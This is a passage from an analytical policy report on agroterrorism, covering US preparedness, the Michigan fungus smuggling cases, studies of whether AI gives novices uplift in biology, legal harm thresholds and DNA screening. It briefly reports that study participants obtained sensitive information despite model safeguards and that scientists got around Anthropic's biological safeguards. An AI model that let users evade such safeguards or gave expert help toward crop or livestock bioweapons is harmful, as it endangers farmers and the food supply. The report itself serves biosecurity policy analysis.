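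The plan is deliberately broad. Matt Allen, who runs the department's homeland security office, asked Congress in February 2026 not to "over-index on just 'biothreats'" and listed satellite navigation, harvest labour and cold storage among the things farms depend on. His argument is reasonable, since a farmer who cannot ship a crop loses money whatever the cause. But such a broad plan is hard to judge as a defence against agroterrorism. The clearest results he reported were an online portal for declaring foreign purchases of farmland, which addressed an earlier audit finding, and a new office for research security. In February the department also reached an agreement with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

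Members of the House committee disagreed about priorities in September 2025. The Republican chairman, Dale Strong, praised the plan and promoted his bill to stop people tied to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from buying farmland. Witnesses agreed that an enemy could misuse such land, but none described an actual case.

The senior Democrat, Timothy Kennedy, said the administration was weakening the country's existing defences. He objected to $134 million in cuts to counterterrorism grants for cities and to the Department of Agriculture's decision days earlier to pause two funding agreements with Cornell University's animal health laboratory, which tests livestock samples for the national network. George supported him and said that if preparedness funding disappeared, "I think we're at risk of being attacked, period."

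That goes too far, because a budget cut does not give anyone a motive. Kennedy's concern about Cornell is better founded, because a weaker laboratory network would delay detection, which would make any outbreak worse. When Kennedy asked the four witnesses to name the greatest threat, two named domestic problems. Vanier chose complacency, and Cristopher Young, a veterinarian at Auburn University, chose the shortage of rural farm vets and the lack of analysis of where the system is vulnerable.

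In RAND's April 2026 work on the Corn Belt, Hoard and colleagues reached similar conclusions about crops, considering disease alongside drought, trade and cyberattacks. They recommended adding crop and livestock diseases to the programs that monitor human diseases, developing sensors that farmers can use in the field, and setting up a fund to pay for urgent research as soon as an outbreak starts. Nearly all of this would also help against natural outbreaks, which makes it easier to justify than a program built around a particular enemy.

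Ella Busch and Jacob Ware, researchers at Georgetown University, gave a much more pessimistic assessment in 2026. According to Beck's summary of their paper, they consider the country badly unprepared, with poor and disjointed security at farm facilities, and think AI may make matters worse. They describe biological agents as an "accessible, low-cost, and plausibly deniable" means of attack for both states and terrorists. Casagrande wrote something similar in 2000, and Beck notes that no such attack has happened.

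Busch and Ware also expect supermarkets, which hold about seven days of supplies, to run short quickly after a successful attack. Panic buying could clear some shelves, but a lasting shortage is less plausible, at least for livestock disease, because an export ban leaves more meat to sell at home. Their criticism of preparedness is better supported than their account of the consequences, because it matches the county survey and the auditors' findings.

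### The Michigan smuggling cases

Strong, Allen and Kelly all cited the same recent example of the danger. In 2024 a Chinese scientist, Zunyong Liu, arrived at Detroit's airport with small samples of *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that attacks wheat, barley, maize and rice. In June 2025 the FBI arrested his girlfriend, Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan. The Justice Department said that scientific literature describes the fungus as a "potential agroterrorism weapon", and the Washington Examiner's *Chinese scientist to be deported after pleading guilty in fungus smuggling case* repeats the phrase.

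None of the charges against Jian accused her of planning an attack. Prosecutors first accused her of conspiracy, smuggling, false statements and visa fraud. The formal charges of September 17 were conspiracy to smuggle, smuggling and false statements, according to Neeley (2025), in *Pathogen Smuggling Plea Deal in Works*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that she pleaded guilty on November 12 to smuggling the fungus and lying to FBI agents about it.

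The prosecutor sought two years in prison, but Judge Susan DeClercq sentenced Jian to the five months she had already served and called the case "very strange" (Michigan Public, 2025). Jian then left the country under her plea agreement (Neeley, 2025, *Chinese National Admits to Smuggling*).

A second researcher, Chengxuan Han, pleaded guilty to three smuggling charges and to making false statements to customs officers. She was sentenced to the three months she had already served. The materials were for her work at a University of Michigan laboratory, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on her sentence.

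Officials have presented these cases as a security warning. Strong told his committee that the materials "could have threatened the health of our crops and our livestock", and Allen quoted the FBI director, Kash Patel, who called the fungus case a "persistent and enduring threat". Permits let the government check what researchers bring in and how they will contain it, which matters because a foreign strain of a familiar fungus may differ from the local ones. Investigators have good reason to worry when people avoid that check and then lie about it. Vanier wanted customs officers to test the plants and animal products they seize, so that the government would know what was arriving.

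However, the cases are very weak evidence of agroterrorism. *Fusarium graminearum* already causes trouble for farmers across the United States, as Food Manufacturing's *What Is Fusarium Graminearum* explains, and it is not a select agent. The phrase "potential agroterrorism weapon" describes a possible use of the fungus and is not evidence of what Jian intended. She wrote in her statement to the court that she was looking for ways to protect crops from disease, Asia Times reported. Because she pleaded guilty, that account was never tested at trial.

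## Whether AI lowers the barriers, 2023 to 2026

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have read it.

Uplift also depends on the user. A novice might use a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to explain laboratory work and suggest what went wrong. A trained biologist needs less of this help and may gain more from a biological AI model, which is trained on data such as genetic or protein sequences and can propose new designs. Most published experiments test novices using language models.

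### The claim about farms

In February 2026 Ashley Grant, the Homeland Security adviser, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that advances in biotechnology and AI "have made it easier for state and non-state actors" to develop and use biological agents against crops and livestock. She cited no study, case or figure to support this in her written testimony.

The Georgetown researchers Busch and Ware are more tentative, saying, in Beck's summary, that AI models without restrictions may allow hostile states and terrorists to create more effective biological weapons. The student review *Food Security as National Security* calls AI in synthetic biology one of the two most pressing new threats to farming and says research on agroterrorism is "woefully behind" on it. The complaint is fair, since none of the main experiments on uplift tested a crop or livestock disease.

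The claim that AI lowers the barriers to agroterrorism also fits badly with the older argument that attacking farms is simple. If attacks were already simple, people were not held back by a lack of knowledge, and AI has little to add. AI could matter more if attacks were hard, but then analysts such as Casagrande overstated the threat for years before these systems existed. Busch and Ware come close to holding both views, because they also describe biological agents as cheap and accessible.

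A weaker but consistent version of the argument is that most of the work may be easy, but a few difficult steps defeat most people, and AI helps with those steps. To test this, researchers would need to know where would-be attackers fail, and there have been too few known attempts to show that. Lack of motive is the best explanation for why there have been so few past attacks, and AI doesn't give anyone a reason to attack a farm.

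### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on uplift in a physical laboratory, which Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Their only training was in safety and general tips on using AI.

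The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

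These numbers are good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Participants worked with a human cell line and a harmless virus that researchers commonly use, not with crop or livestock pathogens. Some of the skills, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, are also useful in veterinary virology, but work on a plant fungus has much less in common with these tasks. The trial also didn't test finding materials, setting up a laboratory, or anything that happens outside one, so it can't show whether AI would help someone cause an outbreak on a farm.

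### What went wrong, and what has changed

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, so poor manual skill could not explain a failure.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, or 21% of the 56, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 whose plan could have worked, of whom 12, or 41%, succeeded.

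The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to show more uplift.

That expectation is reasonable, but the 41% figure probably overstates how well the novices would have done. People who recognized a sound plan may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice. Better answers to old questions also do not show what novices could do with them. The reanalysis makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models but does not provide a replacement figure. Because it used the same transcripts, it adds no direct evidence about farm diseases.

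### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. With AI, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

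Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the comparison does not show that the novices had gained a virologist's expertise. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

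None of the eight tests was specifically about agriculture. One was a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the others covered virology, molecular biology and general science. The result probably applies to written questions about animal and plant disease too, because a model that is good at answering questions about one virus is unlikely to be useless for another. It applies poorly to causing an actual outbreak, because the participants did no practical work.

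### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. If it is essential, even a perfect written answer will not be enough for a novice.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" is used for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure liquids or follow a routine procedure in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a genetic engineering competition each year. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase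 Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

The degrees show that people can learn these skills with teachers, equipment and several years, but not that someone can learn them alone. The Active Site trial tested something closer to that, and about 94% of the participants did not complete the core tasks. However, more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organizers had expected to be difficult because it relies on practical skill. Tacit knowledge therefore looks like a real barrier, but a lower one for some tasks than people assumed.

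SecureBio staff wrote the case against the barrier, worked on the transcript reanalysis and helped with the computer study, so although their work is careful, the three are not independent confirmations.

A good AI tutor might have helped the untrained colleague who failed to continue Anton Dilger's work, but one case from the First World War is not enough to tell how much.

### Experts and biological AI models

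For trained scientists, there is more evidence about what AI tools can do than about misuse. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, according to Peter Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center. These viruses infect bacteria, so the result does not show that a model can design a pathogen that works in cattle or wheat, which are far more complicated hosts.

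The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that scientists must still physically make and test whatever a model proposes. Agroterrorists may also have little reason to want a new design, because the diseases that close export markets already exist and importers react to which disease is reported. Biological AI models seem more relevant to a government with a research program than to a small group that wants to disrupt trade.

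According to a Congressional Research Service summary, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes users who got around the company's biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. They were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. The summary mentions no case involving animal or plant disease, but it is too short to rule one out.

Bergen also reviewed terrorists' record with unconventional weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. He thinks AI may change this pattern, and cites interviews in which former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, said they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of that work involved biology, which suggests that militants will use AI for methods they already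 favour before they try unfamiliar ones.

### Would a farm outbreak count as a catastrophe?

AI developers set thresholds for the harms they try hardest to prevent. Most discussion of these thresholds concerns mass deaths, but an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) could cost billions of dollars without killing any people.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An outbreak without human deaths could qualify, but only if it cost several times more than the high American estimates. In May 2026, OpenAI published another governance framework, which covers biological risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the 2025 definition still applies, a farm outbreak would almost certainly not meet it.

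California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much lower financial threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model giving expert-level help to create or release a biological weapon.

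Past outbreaks give a sense of the scale, although AI had no part in them:

| Outbreak | Estimated loss | Over $1 billion in property? | Hundreds of billions in economic damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 1997 | $378.6 million for the epidemic; about $1.6 billion with the export ban | Only if lost trade counts | No |
| Britain, 2001 | Nearly £1.4 billion (about $2 billion) in compensation to farmers, plus much larger indirect losses | Probably | No |
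| United States, expert estimates for one attack | $10 billion to $30 billion | Probably | No |

The answer under SB 53 depends heavily on what counts as "property". Dead cattle and ruined wheat do, but a court might well exclude financial losses such as lost export contracts or hotel bookings. Most of the cost of an FMD outbreak comes from lost trade and other responses to the disease, so the total can be far above $1 billion while the property loss stays below it. It is also debatable whether to count animals that a government kills as a precaution, since the immediate cause of their death is an official order.

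The phrase "biological weapon" is less of an obstacle. SB 53 does not limit the term to weapons against people. The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents that harm crops and livestock, and the federal criminal law on biological weapons expressly mentions animals and plants.

The harder condition is the model's own contribution, because SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. That exclusion may cover all of a chatbot's help if attacking a farm is as simple as Casagrande thought, but probably not if the attack required real expertise that the model supplied.

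A large outbreak with no human deaths could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but not meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. The practical effect is modest, because SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents. No federal law requires this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which includes a section on governing advanced AI, was a discussion draft in June, and the Congressional Research Service reported in November that Congress had enacted no broad law regulating AI.

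Thresholds are only part of the protection. Safeguards that block requests for help with human pathogens will probably also block many similar requests about animal diseases, because much of the laboratory work is the same. Developers could check this with little effort by including agriculture in their evaluations.

### DNA orders and pathogen data

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders and who the customer is. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify that anyone receiving sequences of concern is legitimate. It gives similar advice to makers of machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

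On November 5, 2026, the White House made buying synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the system workable and wants Congress to extend it to other buyers. Hopkins (2026) adds in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty.

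This system partly covers agriculture. Federal screening policy has used the select agent list as a starting point, and the list includes FMD and other animal and plant diseases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology still has to develop the new policy's standards, which will determine how well suppliers check for agricultural agents. Screening guards against people who build a pathogen from synthetic DNA, while laboratory security rules, import permits and customs inspections have to deal with natural material.

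Some biosecurity researchers would also restrict the data that biological AI models learn from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data as a separate policy area with its own recommendations. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, a large genetic model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, livestock, crops and other complex organisms from its training data.

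Broad limits on data would harm agriculture. A European laboratory was able to link Hungary's 2025 foot-and-mouth disease outbreak to an earlier virus from Pakistan because scientists had shared the older sequence. Restricting the small amount of data that reveals how to make a disease worse would do much less harm than restricting ordinary outbreak sequences. Some members of Congress want to make biological data easier for AI to use, and one Senate bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help.

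### AI for detection and inspection

The best argument for AI in farm defence is that detecting disease early saves a lot of money. Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic began spreading long before it was detected, partly because sheep show only faint symptoms. Software that detected a drop in feeding or a change in how animals walk could prompt a farmer to call a vet sooner.

Politicians of both parties like this idea. Ripon Advance's *Nunn sponsors bipartisan FARM AI Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Zach Nunn and Don Davis introduced a bill in July 2026 to expand farm AI research, and that Nunn listed disease detection among the benefits. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) describes a hearing at which Representative Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could help researchers identify biological risks. Neither Nunn nor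 Crenshaw offered figures on how many outbreaks such tools would catch or how much earlier they would catch them.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The United States has not had FMD since 1929, so nearly every alert for it would be wrong. A system that watched 100,000 herds and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each week would produce 100 false alarms a week, and rural vets, who are already scarce, would have to decide whether to visit each farm. Detection software would be easier to justify if it also found the common illnesses that cost farmers money every year.

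Jeff Cooper told the House committee that Homeland Security is researching ways to identify prohibited farm products at ports of entry. AI could help inspectors choose which bags and containers to open. But a scanner that recognizes a sausage cannot detect a virus in the meat, so someone still has to test it, and Grant's exercise in El Paso found that laboratories were a bottleneck.
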